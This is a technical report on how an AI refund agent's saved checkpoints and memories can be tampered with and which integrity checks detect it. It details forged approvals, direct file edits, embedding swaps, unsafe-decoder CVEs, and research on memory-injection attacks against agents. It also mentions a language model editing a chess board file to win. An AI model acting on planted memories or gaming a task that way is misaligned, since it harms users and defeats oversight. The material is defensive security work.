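PostgreSQL's data checksums, one for every 8-kilobyte page, are meant to detect silent corruption, in which stored data changes without any error from the disk (Greg Sabino Mullane, *Postgres 18 New Default for Data Checksums*). When a checksum doesn't match, PostgreSQL issues a warning and raises an error, according to the database services company credativ (2025).

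Checksums were off by default in version 17. Mullane wrote the change that turned them on for new installations from version 18, the current release. An upgraded server may still lack them, because an administrator can turn them off in the new installation to match the old one, which credativ lists as one of two ways to upgrade. The shop therefore has to check the server's `data_checksums` setting rather than rely on the version number.

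Suppose the checksums are on and a database administrator uses an `UPDATE` to change C5 to $800. PostgreSQL changes the row in memory and records the change in its write-ahead log. When it later writes the page to disk, it computes a checksum from the new content. The agent's next read passes because the page contains exactly what PostgreSQL wrote. If the server crashes just after the administrator commits the change, PostgreSQL restores the forged $800 from the log, as it would a genuine amount.

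An attacker who edits PostgreSQL's files directly also has to update the checksum, but computing it requires no secret. According to the manual page for *pg_checksums*, a tool that works on a stopped server, enabling checksums rewrites every block whose checksum has changed. An attacker who controls the files could disable checksums, alter a page and enable them again, and the tool would compute a valid checksum for the altered page.

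### Damage and authorship

A page checksum can detect random damage to a file because such damage is unlikely to leave the data and the checksum matching. It cannot be used to identify who wrote the data, since the calculation uses nothing that only the refund agent has. The same database software handles changes from the agent and the administrator, and it computes the checksum the same way for both.

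The database verifies who is logging in and uses permissions to determine which accounts may run an `UPDATE`, but the page checksum includes neither the user's identity nor their permissions. Even a log of account names would not identify an intruder using the agent's stolen password.

The checksum can still help staff investigate. If C5 contains $800 and its page passes the check, a failing disk is an unlikely cause, so they should look for a program or person that wrote the amount. If the page fails, they know it is damaged but not why, since a careless edit to the file can produce the same error as a bad disk.

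## What can be changed through SQL and in the database file

An attacker can make the refund agent load $800 instead of $80 in two ways. If they have a database password, they can send an SQL command that tells the database software to edit the row. If they have access to the server's disk, they can open the database file in another program and change its bytes. Both methods can lead to the same false refund, but they leave different traces.

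### Five edits to thread T-17

The rest of this report tests every integrity check against the same five edits. The edits start from the refund agent's SQLite file after the crash, with C1 to C5 in the `checkpoints` table and no money paid.

| Test edit | Change in the store | Checkpoint the agent loads |
|---|---|---|
| Changed amount | $80 becomes $800 in the `checkpoint` column of C5 | C5, with the false amount |
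| Forged approval | A new row, C6, claims that a reviewer approved a refund of $300 | C6 |
| Copied approval | A genuine approval from another thread, T-22, appears under T-17 | The copy from T-22 |
| Deleted row | C5 disappears | C4 |
| Old file | Yesterday's copy replaces the whole file | C4, as it stood yesterday |

No separate column holds the amount, so to change it the attacker reads the bytes in the `checkpoint` column, decodes them, replaces 80 with 800 wherever it appears, encodes the result and writes it back with an `UPDATE`. The row's identifier stays the same, so C5 is still the newest checkpoint.

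To forge the approval, the attacker can copy C5's encoded state, change the amount to $300 and add a message in which a reviewer agrees to it. The version counters from C5 already mark the payment node as due. The new row, C6, needs T-17 in `thread_id` and an identifier that sorts after C5's. Identifiers begin with a time, so the attacker could choose one dated next year. Genuine checkpoints that LangGraph saves later would then sort before C6, and the agent could load C6 again at every restart until someone removed it.

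The attacker can copy an approval without decoding it. Suppose a reviewer has approved a $150 refund for another customer in T-22, and that row is slightly newer than C5. A single `INSERT` can copy the row and replace T-22 with T-17. The database accepts the copy because the thread is part of the primary key. The encoded bytes need not conflict with the new location. The sample checkpoint in *langgraph checkpoint sqlite*, LangChain's documentation for the JavaScript version, contains an identifier, a time, channel values and version counters, but no thread identifier. If the row from T-22 were older than C5, the attacker would also have to give it a larger `checkpoint_id`, which would no longer match the copy inside the bytes.

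Deleting C5 makes C4 the newest row, so the agent finds the case still waiting for approval. LangGraph stores a node's output in the `writes` table under the checkpoint the node started from, so the output that led to C5 is stored under C4. The test edit deletes that output too, because LangGraph might otherwise apply it on restart and recreate the approval.

The old file dates from yesterday evening, when T-17 was waiting for its reviewer. Replacing the current file with it also returns every other thread to yesterday's state, and the refund rule too if the long-term memory shares the file. Every row the agent then reads is genuine, so many checks accept an old copy.

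An attacker who can insert rows can forge an approval or copy an existing one, because both attacks only add a row. Changing the amount or deleting a row requires the ability to edit existing data. Replacing the database file with an older copy requires write access to the disk.

### Columns outside the encoded state

An attacker can also change what LangGraph loads without touching the `checkpoint` column. If they change C5's `thread_id` from T-17 to T-99, the agent loads C4 for T-17. If they give C3 the largest `checkpoint_id` in the thread, the agent loads C3. A hash of the encoded state alone would still match after either change.

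The `type` column selects the decoder. In the loading code that Porat printed, the label `null` makes LangGraph return nothing, `bytes` makes it return the data without decoding it, and an unknown label raises an error. An attacker can therefore prevent T-17 from resuming by changing only this label. The code accepts `pickle`, a Python format that can run commands as it loads, only if a developer has enabled it.

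Changing `parent_checkpoint_id` doesn't affect which row LangGraph chooses. In the standard SQLite layout, it doesn't change the restored state either, because C5 contains the whole state. The parent link matters with `DeltaChannel`, a beta option that stores only changes. For PostgreSQL, LangChain describes a lookup that goes back through a thread until it finds a stored starting value, or seed, then collects the writes from the checkpoints in between. If C5's parent link pointed to C2 instead of C4, the rebuilt conversation could lack the messages the agent added at C3 and C4.

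An edit to `metadata` mainly misleads people and programs that search the history. Changing a user's name there hides the checkpoint from a search for that user. The attacker could also label the forged C6 with the source `loop` to make it look like the result of a normal step.

### One stored value in several checkpoints

In the PostgreSQL layout, one edit can change several checkpoints at once, depending on where LangGraph stored the value. If C4 and C5 share one message list in the `checkpoint_blobs` table, editing that list changes the conversation in both, so comparing them would not reveal the tampering.

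According to logicpanel's *langgraph checkpoint postgres*, the description of a third-party package for the JavaScript version, Python LangGraph stores plain numbers and strings directly in the checkpoint row. If the $80 refund is stored as a plain number, C3, C4 and C5 each have their own copy, and an edit to C5 leaves the copies in C3 and C4 unchanged. If the developer stores the refund as a record with several fields, such as the amount and the order number, the record would go into `checkpoint_blobs`, and one edit could change the amount in all three checkpoints.

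`DeltaChannel` extends this effect, because any change to a seed carries over to every checkpoint that LangGraph rebuilds from it. The LangGraph checkpointer for CockroachDB, another SQL database, is modelled on the PostgreSQL one and has the same three tables, so shared values could expose it in the same way.

Deleting a shared value can also go unnoticed. The loading query in LangChain's *SELECT_SQL*, written for one PostgreSQL variant, uses an inner join to match a checkpoint's version numbers to stored values, so if a value is missing, the query returns the others without an error.

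### Editing the bytes of a row

An attacker who edits the database file directly doesn't need to send the database software a command. *Detecting Database File Tampering through Page Carving* (Wagner, Rasin et al., 2018) considers a system administrator who controls the server but has no special rights in the database. This person can change a value in a table with a short Python script. The database software doesn't check permissions, record a query or run triggers, which are commands that a developer attaches to a table to run whenever a row changes. The file system's journal may record the write, but an administrator can turn the journal off.

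To make such an edit, the attacker has to know how a page stores its rows. Wagner and colleagues divide a page into three parts. The header contains items such as a checksum, a count of rows and the position of the free space. The row directory lists where each row starts. The rows contain the values and details such as the number of columns and the length of each text value. This description covers PostgreSQL and seven other systems but not SQLite, whose pages also have a header, a list of row positions and the rows.

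A new value is easiest to write when it takes up the same space as the old one. In msgpack, the numbers 80 and 120 each take one byte, so an attacker could change an $80 refund to $120 by overwriting a single byte and correcting the page's checksum, if it has one. Changing 80 to 800 would make the encoded state two bytes longer, because 800 takes three bytes. According to Wagner and colleagues, when a row no longer fits, an attacker erases the old version, writes the new one into free space, and updates the directory and the header. The attacker could avoid this by removing two characters from a message in the same state to keep the total length the same.

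To add the forged C6, the attacker would write a complete row into free space, add its position to the directory, raise the row count and correct the checksum. To wipe C5, they would overwrite the row with zeros and remove its directory entry. Wiping destroys more evidence than an SQL `DELETE`, which in most databases only marks a row as deleted.

The database checks its rules only when it processes a command. Wagner and colleagues added five rows directly to a PostgreSQL file. The rows had primary keys that were already in the table and referred to a supplier that did not exist. PostgreSQL would have rejected them in an `INSERT`, but it didn't check rows already in the file.

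### Cached pages and the write-ahead log

A running database can undo an edit to its file. It keeps recently used pages in memory and writes changed ones back to disk later. If it has a changed copy of C5's page in memory when the attacker edits the file, that copy will eventually overwrite the edit. If the copy in memory is unchanged, the edit survives, but the agent may keep reading $80 until the database next fetches the page from disk.

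SQLite's write-ahead log creates a similar problem for the attacker. If the newest version of C5's page is still in the log file, SQLite reads that version and later copies it over the edited page. An attacker who replaces the main file with yesterday's copy must also remove or replace the log, because SQLite may otherwise combine today's pages with yesterday's.

Shutting down the database first avoids most of these difficulties, and Wagner and colleagues did this in their experiments. They recomputed the checksums of the PostgreSQL pages and turned off checksum validation in MySQL and Oracle. A shutdown normally leaves entries in the system's logs, although the same administrator can suspend logging or edit the logs. An attacker with full control of the machine could instead pause the database process, release its lock on the file, make the edit and resume the process.

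These experiments weaken an earlier claim by some of the same researchers. In *Carving Database Storage to Detect and Trace Security Breaches* (2017), Wagner, Rasin and colleagues called direct edits extremely challenging because a mistake in an index, header or checksum can crash the database. That risk may deter a hurried intruder, but it offers little protection against someone who has practised on a copy of the file.

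### When an index disagrees with its table

The 2018 method checks for mismatches between a table and its indexes. An index contains copies of values from one or more columns, each with a pointer to its row. An attacker who edits the file has to update both the table and the index by hand to avoid a mismatch.

To find mismatches, investigators need to read the file without relying on the database software, a technique called page carving. The tool DBCarver determines a database product's page layout by loading made-up data into the product and analyzing the resulting file. It can then extract rows, including deleted ones, and index entries from a copy of any file the product has written. Another tool, DBStorageAuditor, compares the rows with the index entries. Wagner and colleagues tested it on a PostgreSQL table of orders.

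| Change to the file | What the indexes revealed |
|---|---|
| Added 5 rows | None of the 5 had an index entry |
| Changed the revenue in 41 rows | The revenue index exposed 40, and an index of hashed revenues exposed all 41 |
| Erased 3,085 rows | Each index had 3,085 entries that pointed to no valid row |

The ordinary index did not reveal the change to one revenue figure because the researchers had raised it by 1 in both the table and the index, which left the index in the correct order. The second index was ordered by hash, and hashes of neighbouring numbers are usually far apart, so it exposed the change. One of the added rows also made the total revenue for one date differ by 100,000 depending on whether PostgreSQL used the index or read the whole table.

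For the refund agent, the method would miss the most damaging of these edits. SQLite's index for the primary key of `checkpoints` covers the thread, namespace and identifier, but not the encoded state, so if an attacker changes $80 to $800 in the file, the index still matches the table. Wagner and colleagues say they could not draw any conclusion about columns without an index.

If the attacker adds C6 to the file but forgets the index entry, SQLite's `integrity_check` should report the mismatch. The forgery might fail anyway, because SQLite would probably use the index to find the newest row and return C5. Wiping C5 leaves an index entry with no matching row, which the same check should report. Yesterday's file passes the check because its table and indexes are equally old. All the edits made through SQL also pass.

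A developer could add an index on a hash of the encoded state, so that changing an amount would leave a mismatch unless the attacker also updated the index. Wagner and colleagues assume that a server administrator does not know the hash function, but this is doubtful because the database stores the definition of each index in its own files.

Routine maintenance can also remove the evidence. When an administrator rebuilds an index, the database recreates it from the current table, including any false rows. Pages from the old index may survive for a while. After a rebuild on a table that had held 2,000 rows, all the old index pages remained in Oracle's storage, but only two remained in MySQL's.

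### Traces of deleted rows

An edit through SQL keeps the indexes consistent, but it can leave earlier data in the file. After a `DELETE`, the bytes of C5 may stay in the page until a new row overwrites them. Slides published by Internet2 (2017) show a deleted row in DBCarver's output for a SQLite file from an Android device. If investigators recovered C5 this way, they would know that T-17 had once gone beyond C4.

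They would still have to find out whether the deletion was legitimate, since the shop also removes old threads. The method in the 2017 paper by Wagner and colleagues compares each recovered row with the `DELETE` commands in the database's audit log and flags any row that no command explains. A broad legitimate command can hide a malicious deletion if its conditions also match that row. The method also doesn't identify who deleted the row.

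*SoK*, a 2026 survey of database forensics by Lenard, Rasin and Wagner, notes that a carver can't recover a deleted row once new data has overwritten it. Backups sometimes preserve rows that the live file has lost. The survey describes tests on five database systems, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, in which deleted rows still appeared in backup files.

### Audit tables and append-only rules

Developers can also record changes by creating an audit table in the same database and a trigger that adds an entry after every change to `checkpoints`. If a careless intruder changed C5 with an `UPDATE`, the audit table would contain the time and the original bytes. An intruder with more rights could delete the entry, or remove the trigger before the edit and restore it afterwards. A direct edit to the database file would not run the trigger.

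PostgreSQL has event triggers that can log many changes to the database's structure, such as the removal of a table, but SQLite has no event triggers. Nissan (2025), in *MemTraceDB*, a study of evidence in database memory, argues that triggers cannot log reads or structural changes, but the claim about structural changes is too broad.

Triggers can also reject every `UPDATE` and `DELETE` on `checkpoints` to try to make the table append-only. In SQLite, an attacker limited to SQL could still replace C5 with a version that contains $800, because `INSERT OR REPLACE` removes the existing row without running delete triggers by default. The forged and copied approvals also succeed, because LangGraph has to be able to insert checkpoints and resumes from the newest one. The rule doesn't protect against the old file either, because yesterday's copy includes yesterday's audit table, which matches the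 checkpoints in that copy.

Some commercial databases have stronger rules built in. According to Lenard and colleagues, Oracle's blockchain tables reject updates and deletions and link each row to the previous one with a hash. Microsoft's SQL Server Ledger produces digests that an auditor can keep elsewhere. The survey found no equivalent in PostgreSQL or MySQL.

### memorywire's audit log

memorywire, the common format for agent memory, comes with an audit log that has the same weakness. The log shares a SQLite file with the memories it describes, and only memorywire's own code keeps it append-only. It records every saved memory and every search, so staff can trace a false memory back to the call that planted it. A write that bypasses memorywire produces no entry.

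The approval feature can fail in the same way. When a memory needs a person's approval, memorywire saves it with -1 in the `deleted_at` column, and searches skip it. When a reviewer approves the memory, the software clears that field. An attacker with SQL access can clear it too, and the agent will then find the memory as if someone had approved it. A careful auditor might notice that the log contains no approval, but the attacker could insert an entry with a reviewer's name.

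Munirathinam plans to add a column that links each entry to the previous one with a hash, regular exports to storage that does not permit changes, and a read-only database account for the review interface. Only the exports would protect evidence from someone who can rewrite the whole file.

Cleaning up after an attack also depends on columns that the attacker can edit. Munirathinam compared seven ways to clean a store that contained 30 planted memories. Deleting everything from untrusted sources worked best, scoring 0.64 on a measure on which doing nothing and erasing the whole store both score zero. But if an attacker entered a trusted source in the `source` column of a planted memory, this method would keep it.

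### Administrators who control the logs

A log that the database server writes outside its tables is harder for an ordinary user to alter, but a database administrator may control it too. In PostgreSQL, an administrator can stop the pgAudit extension from logging with one command, make a change and turn logging back on. Wagner, Nissan and Rasin (2023), in *Database memory forensics*, point out that hash chains can reveal an altered log entry but not a change made while logging was off, because the log has no entry for it. Nissan adds that PostgreSQL and MySQL keep some of these logs as readable text, so an attacker with access to the files can remove individual lines.

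The lower-level logs that databases keep for recovery are harder to edit, but Nissan describes a way around them in MySQL. The attacker starts a new log file, runs the malicious commands, starts another file and deletes the middle one. The deletion may leave a larger gap than Nissan suggests, because MySQL's purge command deletes every log file older than the one specified.

Nissan's tool, MemTraceDB, analyzes a snapshot of the running MySQL process's memory. It recovers the connected users, up to ten recent queries for each, and a longer list of queries from all users. In Nissan's experiments, the longer list could hold about 9,997 queries. A server handling 100 queries a second would fill it in under two minutes, so investigators would need frequent snapshots to catch a single `UPDATE`.

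Nissan argues that attackers cannot easily tamper with this evidence, which is plausible for a database administrator who can only send commands. But someone with full control of the server could alter the process's memory directly, as the 2018 paper on file tampering notes, and stopping the database to edit its files would destroy the evidence.

These methods are hard to apply to the refund agent's SQLite file because SQLite has no server and runs inside whichever program opens the file. If an attacker changes C5 from their own program, the query exists only in that program's memory, so the agent's process has no record of it.

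## What happens when altered state is loaded

Altered state can cause harm in two ways once an agent loads it. False data may change the agent's decision, such as making it pay $800 instead of $80, but the attacker can then misuse only the tools and permissions the agent has been given. The stored bytes may also make the program run the attacker's commands during decoding, before the agent decides anything, which gives the attacker control of the process itself.

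### Data for code and data for a model

Some stored values go straight to ordinary code. If an intruder has changed the amount in C5 to $800, the payment node pays $800 every time, because no step between the store and the payment involves judgement. *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories* (Patlan, Sheng et al., 2025) mentions a similar case in which a language model playing chess against the program Stockfish edited the file that held the board position. Stockfish loaded the altered position and resigned because it was losing.

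Other stored values reach a language model as text. A false message makes some next steps more likely, but the model may ignore it or check it against another source. *Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which compares coding agents with operating systems, tested this by putting a forged date in a note and giving agents tasks that depended on the date, such as renewing a certificate. The forged date changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents looked up the time with a system command. When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs.

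The refund agent could make a similar check by looking up the order again before it pays, but a developer would have to add that check in code. The next node after C5 is the payment node, so no model reads the altered amount before the money goes out.

### Forged messages in coding agents' transcripts

Li and colleagues also tested what happens when someone adds a false message to a saved conversation. They used three coding agents that run in a terminal: Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI.

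Each run used a fresh container with no route to the internet. The researchers gave the task on the command line, without the interactive interface, and connected all three programs to the same model, gpt-6.1-sol. They then added a forged record to a saved transcript, in the program's own format, and resumed the session.

The forged record reached the model as a user message in all 24 runs, eight for each program. In 18 control runs, the researchers added records in the wrong format, and the programs ignored them every time. The programs therefore checked a record's format but not who had written it. The researchers' first forgery had the wrong format by mistake. If they had stopped there, they would have concluded that all three programs reject forged records.

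How a model treats a message depends on its role as well as its text. Developers train models to follow the user's instructions over instructions in a web page or tool result, and many defences mark such outside text as untrusted. A forged user message avoids both protections because the model cannot distinguish it from one the user typed.

The forged records contained harmless text, so the experiment didn't measure whether the model would obey a harmful message. Li and colleagues report no attack success rates, and they tested only one model and one version of each program. They notified the vendors but did not class the behaviour as an exploit in itself, because it requires write access to the user's files.

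Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts when run in a permission mode that bypasses the usual approvals. Gemini CLI's attempt failed only because a filter rejected a piece of shell syntax in the command. Hidden instructions on a web page might therefore lead an agent to write a false user message in its transcript that takes effect in the next session.

When resumed, none of the three programs restored the earlier session's permission mode, so a forged record can't rely on permissions the user granted before. In Claude Code, a scheduled task did survive the restart, but it did not run during the 200-second wait.

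### Altered history in ElizaOS

In an earlier study, Patlan and colleagues traced altered data through to a payment. They studied ElizaOS, an open-source framework for agents that hold cryptocurrency wallets and post on social media. They found that it kept its entire conversation history, across all users and applications, in one external database and regularly added that history to the model's input.

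The researchers inserted a fake earlier user message into this database, instructing the agent to send all future token transfers to the attacker's address. When a user later requested an ordinary transfer to another recipient, the agent sent the tokens to the attacker. The user's request contained nothing malicious, so a filter on incoming messages would not have detected the attack.

This transfer took place on a test network for the Cosmos blockchain, where tokens have no real value. In the same study, a malicious reply on the social network X led to a real payment of 0.001 ether, without any change to the database. The database edit is a single demonstration, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often it does.

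Because the history was shared, the attack could also affect users who had never interacted with the attacker. In another test, the researchers planted a false history by chatting with the agent on Discord, and the agent then redirected a transfer for a different user on X.

Patlan and colleagues tried to defend the agent by wrapping text from X in tags and telling the model to treat it as data. This stopped the simple attack through a reply, but it failed when the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel, because the record of that transfer made the attacker's request look normal. An attacker with write access to the database could try the same trick by inserting a false record of a past transfer, which would not need to contain an instruction.

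### How often models act on a false memory

To measure the risk, Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench, a benchmark with more than 150 cryptocurrency tasks and more than 500 attacks. They gave four models the same malicious text in two settings. In one, the text appeared in a tool result, with persuasive wording that mentioned the user and the model by name. In the other, the text followed a neutral sentence saying that the software had retrieved it from memory.

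Attacks through memory succeeded more often than attacks through tool results against all four models tested: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. Against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the strongest, attacks through tool results almost never worked, while attacks through memory succeeded in 55.1% of cases. Stronger models resisted both kinds of attack better, so current models, which are several generations newer, may do better still, but the benchmark can't show by how much.

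A system prompt that required the user's confirmation before any financial transaction helped against blunt attacks but worked less well when the planted memory was more manipulative. One such memory included a false statement that the action was already approved and needed no confirmation. The forged approval in the refund agent's store is the same kind of statement.

Further training helped much more. Training a smaller model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, on examples of planted memories reduced the success rate of 121 attacks in simple tasks from 85.1% to 1.7%. This training teaches a model to ignore instructions it finds in memory, so it may not protect against an edited amount, which contains no instruction. In one benchmark task, the agent must withdraw as much ether as the user last staked (locked up as a deposit). If an attacker changed that figure in the record the agent consults, even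 an agent trained to ignore planted instructions could withdraw the wrong sum.

A follow-up, *Context manipulation attacks* (2025), extends the attack to web-browsing agents. It covers direct edits to conversation logs and state files and adds "plan injection", in which the attacker changes the agent's saved plan for a task. LangGraph's checkpoints contain no such plan, but the version counters have a similar function. An attacker who edited the counters in C4 might make the payment node run before anyone had approved the refund.

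### Edited memories and edited checkpoints

LangGraph loads the newest checkpoint whenever T-17 resumes, so an edit to C5 is certain to reach the agent. An edit to a long-term memory has no effect until the agent retrieves that memory. If the refund agent's code fetches the rule `refund_limit` by its key before every refund, an edit to that rule is just as certain to reach the agent, and it affects more customers because all threads share the rule.

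If the agent finds its memories by search, the attack has to succeed twice. The search has to return the false memory, and the model has to act on it. The overall success rate is

P(attack succeeds) = P(retrieved) × P(model acts on it, given that it was retrieved).

CrAIBench measures only how often a model acts on a planted memory, not how often a search retrieves it, because the benchmark places the memory directly in the model's input. If a search retrieved the memory in half of the relevant cases, and the model then acted on it at the 55.1% rate that Patlan and colleagues measured, the attack would succeed about 28% of the time.

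Some agents load memories without a search. ElizaOS added records of past transactions to the model's input every time. In tests by Li and colleagues, all three coding agents loaded text they had written to a memory file into the model's input at the next session. A note in the user-level memory file appeared in every project. An attacker who can edit such a file doesn't need the altered text to match a search.

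False memories can also spread to other records. Once the refund agent has read a false rule, LangGraph may save the rule's text in the thread's message history. Correcting the rule later doesn't remove that copy from the checkpoint. Li and colleagues saw this with coding agents, where deleting a note left its text in the session transcript.

### When the text and the embedding disagree

An attacker can edit a memory's text and its embedding separately. The search selects memories by comparing embeddings alone, and the model receives only their text. LangGraph computes the embedding when it saves a memory, so an SQL `UPDATE` to the text leaves the old embedding in place.

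A common way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity. For a query with embedding q and a memory with embedding e, it is

similarity = (q · e) / (|q| |e|),

where q · e is the sum of the products of matching numbers and |q| and |e| are the lengths of the two vectors. The result ranges from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match.

Two numbers per embedding are enough to show the effect, although real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands. Suppose the agent searches for the refund limit, the query's embedding is (0.8, 0.6), and the search returns the two closest memories.

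| Memory | Text | Embedding | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|---|
| `refund_limit` | Refunds above $200 need human review | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 |
| `return_address` | Customers send returns to the main warehouse | (1, 0) | 0.80 |
| `phone_hours` | The phone line opens at 9 a.m. | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

If an attacker changes $200 to $1,000 in the text but leaves the embedding alone, the similarity is still 0.96, and the search returns the false rule first, as it did the genuine one.

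The attacker can also hide the genuine rule from the agent without changing its text. If they change its embedding to (0.6, −0.8), the similarity falls to 0 and the search returns the other two memories instead. Anyone who reads the table will still see the correct rule.

An attacker can make the agent more likely to retrieve a false memory by replacing that memory's embedding with one copied from a memory the agent often retrieves. The false memory's text can then be about anything, and the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the model that produced the embedding.

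Staff could check for these edits by recomputing each text's embedding and comparing it with the stored one. This should expose a hidden rule or a copied embedding, because the stored embedding would be far from the one the text produces. It would probably miss the change from $200 to $1,000, because the two sentences are so similar that their embeddings should be close. An attacker with access to the same embedding model can also compute an embedding that matches the new text.

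### How decoding can run code

Simple msgpack data is safe to decode in this respect, because turning bytes back into numbers, text or lists only copies data. Python programs also use more complex objects, such as exact decimal numbers, dates and chat messages. LangGraph saves these using msgpack's extension mechanism, storing the names of the object's type and the module that defines it, along with the value from which to rebuild the object. For a refund stored as an exact decimal number, the bytes amount to an instruction to build a `Decimal` from the text "80.00".

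In the vulnerable version that Porat analysed, the decoder imported the named module, looked up the name inside it, called the result and passed it the stored value. Python uses the same operation to create an object and to call a function, and the decoder did not check whether the name belonged to a data type. An attacker could therefore name a function that runs operating system commands and supply a command as the value. LangGraph would run that command when it tried to rebuild the object.

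The command runs before LangGraph has worked out the next node and before any code can examine the decoded state. A check on the refund amount would come too late, so an integrity check has to examine the stored bytes before the program decodes them.

The command could also run before T-17 resumes, because LangGraph's function for listing a thread's history decodes every row it returns. A staff member who opens the history to investigate a suspicious refund could trigger it.

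If loading altered state runs an attacker's command, that command has the same privileges as the agent's process. If the process holds the secret key for the integrity checks, the attacker can read it. An attacker who could previously only edit the database can then forge rows that pass any check based on that key.

### The LangGraph vulnerabilities

Four flaws in how LangGraph handles checkpoints, each with a CVE number, became public between December 2025 and June 2026.

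| Flaw | What an attacker needs | Affected versions | Fixed in | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2025-67644, SQL injection in the SQLite checkpointer | Control of the field names in a history filter | `langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite` 3.0.0 and earlier | 3.0.1 | 10 December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-28277, unsafe msgpack decoding | The ability to change stored checkpoint bytes, or to inject a row into a query's results | `langgraph` 1.0.9 and earlier | 1.0.10 | 5 March 2026 |
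| CVE-2026-27022, query injection in the Redis checkpointer | Control of a history filter | `langgraph-checkpoint-redis` before 1.0.2 | 1.0.2 | 18 February 2026 |
| CVE-2026-48775, unsafe JSON decoding | The ability to change stored checkpoint bytes | `langgraph` before 1.2.2 and `langgraph-checkpoint` before 4.1.1 | 1.2.2 and 4.1.1 | 16 June 2026 |

Porat reported the first three to LangChain on 19 November 2025. Other researchers found the SQL injection and the msgpack flaw independently.

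The SQL injection let an attacker add a row to the results of a history search. The maintainers' GitHub advisory, *LangGraph's SQLite is vulnerable to SQL injection via metadata filter key* (2025), warns that anyone who controlled the filter's field names could run any SQL query against the database. MITRE's *CVE-2025-67644* (2025) lists the fix as version 3.0.1, which LangChain released on 10 December.

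The injection let Porat reach the msgpack decoder without write access to the store, because LangGraph decoded the injected row even though it was never in the `checkpoints` table. Applications on LangChain's hosted service were not vulnerable to this attack because the service uses PostgreSQL.

Porat also found weaker versions of the problem in the SQLite and PostgreSQL checkpointers. LangGraph inserted some values declared as integers, such as the maximum number of results, directly into its queries. Python doesn't enforce type declarations at runtime, so a string containing SQL could have replaced the number. LangChain fixed these queries too.

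The fix for the SQL injection broke the attack chain, but the msgpack decoder remained unsafe for almost three more months. During that time, someone who could change the stored bytes could still have run code when LangGraph loaded them. The decoder fix appeared on 5 March 2026 in `langgraph` 1.0.10. Porat also lists version 4.0.1 of `langgraph-checkpoint`, the package that contains the decoder.

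The Redis flaw resembled the SQL injection, but its known effect was to let users get around access controls. GitLab's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) explains that LangGraph inserted filter names and values into a Redis search query without escaping special characters, so a user could change the logic of the search. In the refund agent's case, one customer might be able to read another customer's checkpoints. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-27022* (2026) rates its severity 6.5 out of 10. Both entries place the flaw in the JavaScript package, and neither mentions code execution.

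The fourth flaw affected a different LangGraph decoder, which rebuilds Python objects from JSON. In an article of 11 June 2026, Porat had judged that this decoder did not lead to code execution. MITRE's *LangGraph Checkpoint* (2026), published five days later, warns that it could. The attacker again needs to change the stored bytes, and CISA had recorded no exploitation.

LangGraph normally saves checkpoints as msgpack, but an attacker who can edit the row can change its `type` from `msgpack` to `json` and replace the bytes to match. A team that had secured only its msgpack decoder would probably have remained exposed until it installed the June fix. The flaw in LangGraph's cache also involved unsafe decoding, and OSV lists version 4.0.0 of `langgraph-checkpoint` as the fix.

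In a more recent flaw, an agent could load the wrong state without any forged data. According to an August 2026 entry in the vulnerability database GCVE, the JavaScript version of LangGraph could leak one customer's checkpoints to another if an application passed it untrusted configuration values without checking that they were text. The entry lists version 1.3.1 as the fix. Applications that issued their own thread identifiers and rejected non-text values were not affected.

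### Restricting the decoder to approved types

The usual remedy for unsafe decoding is an allowlist of the types the decoder may rebuild. The decoder rejects anything else named in the stored bytes. Because the list contains no function that runs operating system commands, an attacker can no longer make LangGraph call one.

In LangGraph, this protection is off by default. According to GitHub's advisory on the msgpack flaw, the patched version (1.0.10) still rebuilds any type and only logs a warning for unregistered ones, unless a developer turns on strict mode. Setting the environment variable `LANGGRAPH_STRICT_MSGPACK` to true turns it on.

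Strict mode always permits a small set of types, including dates, exact decimal numbers and file paths. When LangGraph compiles an agent's graph, it adds the declared types of the agent's state and LangChain's common message classes to this set, so developers don't have to list every type by hand.

Some checkpointers don't support the automatic allowlist, and LangGraph may then skip the restriction with only a warning. A developer can also supply a custom function for rebuilding objects, which replaces the standard one and can bypass the allowlist. The maintainers advise against such functions unless the checkpoint data is fully trusted.

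Even a perfect allowlist would not detect a refund changed from 80 to 800, because it checks types, not values. If C5 stores the amount as a plain number, msgpack decodes it without checking the list, and if C5 stores it as a `Decimal`, that type is on the list. The forged approval also loads, because the false message from the reviewer belongs to an approved message class. An attacker could also change a stored file path to direct an agent to a different file.

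The copied approval, the deleted row and the old file also pass strict mode, because in those cases the agent loads only bytes that LangGraph wrote. All five test edits therefore get through.

To catch the $800 refund, the shop would need to check the refund's value, not just its type. The payment service could compare each refund with the price in the order records and reject $800 for an $80 order. This works only if the intruder can't also change the order records. It also wouldn't catch a forged approval for an $80 refund on an $80 order, because the order records don't show whether the reviewer approved it.

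## Checksums, hashes and hash chains without a secret key

Unlike LangGraph's strict mode, a hash depends on every byte of a checkpoint, and a program can verify it before decoding anything. The hashes in this section need no secret key, so anyone with read access to the store can verify them, but an attacker with write access can also replace them.

### Collision-resistant hashes

A hash function H computes a fixed-length value, called a digest, from data. SHA-256, a common choice for agent logs, produces 256 bits, which programs usually write as 64 characters. H is collision-resistant if nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest. Such pairs must exist, because there are more possible inputs than digests, but the best general method of finding one for SHA-256 takes about 2^128 attempts.

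With an ordinary checksum, an attacker who changes $80 to $800 can often adjust unimportant bytes until the altered data has the old checksum. They can't do this with SHA-256, so they have to replace the stored digest too. If the digest is in another column of the same row, they can change the data and the digest in the same `UPDATE`, so SHA-256 is hardly better than a checksum against an attacker who can edit the row.

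### A chain over T-17

Separate digests for each row also can't show that a row is missing. A hash chain addresses this by including the previous digest in each new one:

h_i = H(i, record_i, h_(i−1))

Here, i is the record's position, record_i is its content, and h_0 is a fixed, public starting value. LangGraph has no such chain, so suppose the shop's developer adds a `digest` column to `checkpoints` and fills it in for every new row. To verify T-17, a program starts from h_0, recomputes each digest in order and compares it with the stored one.

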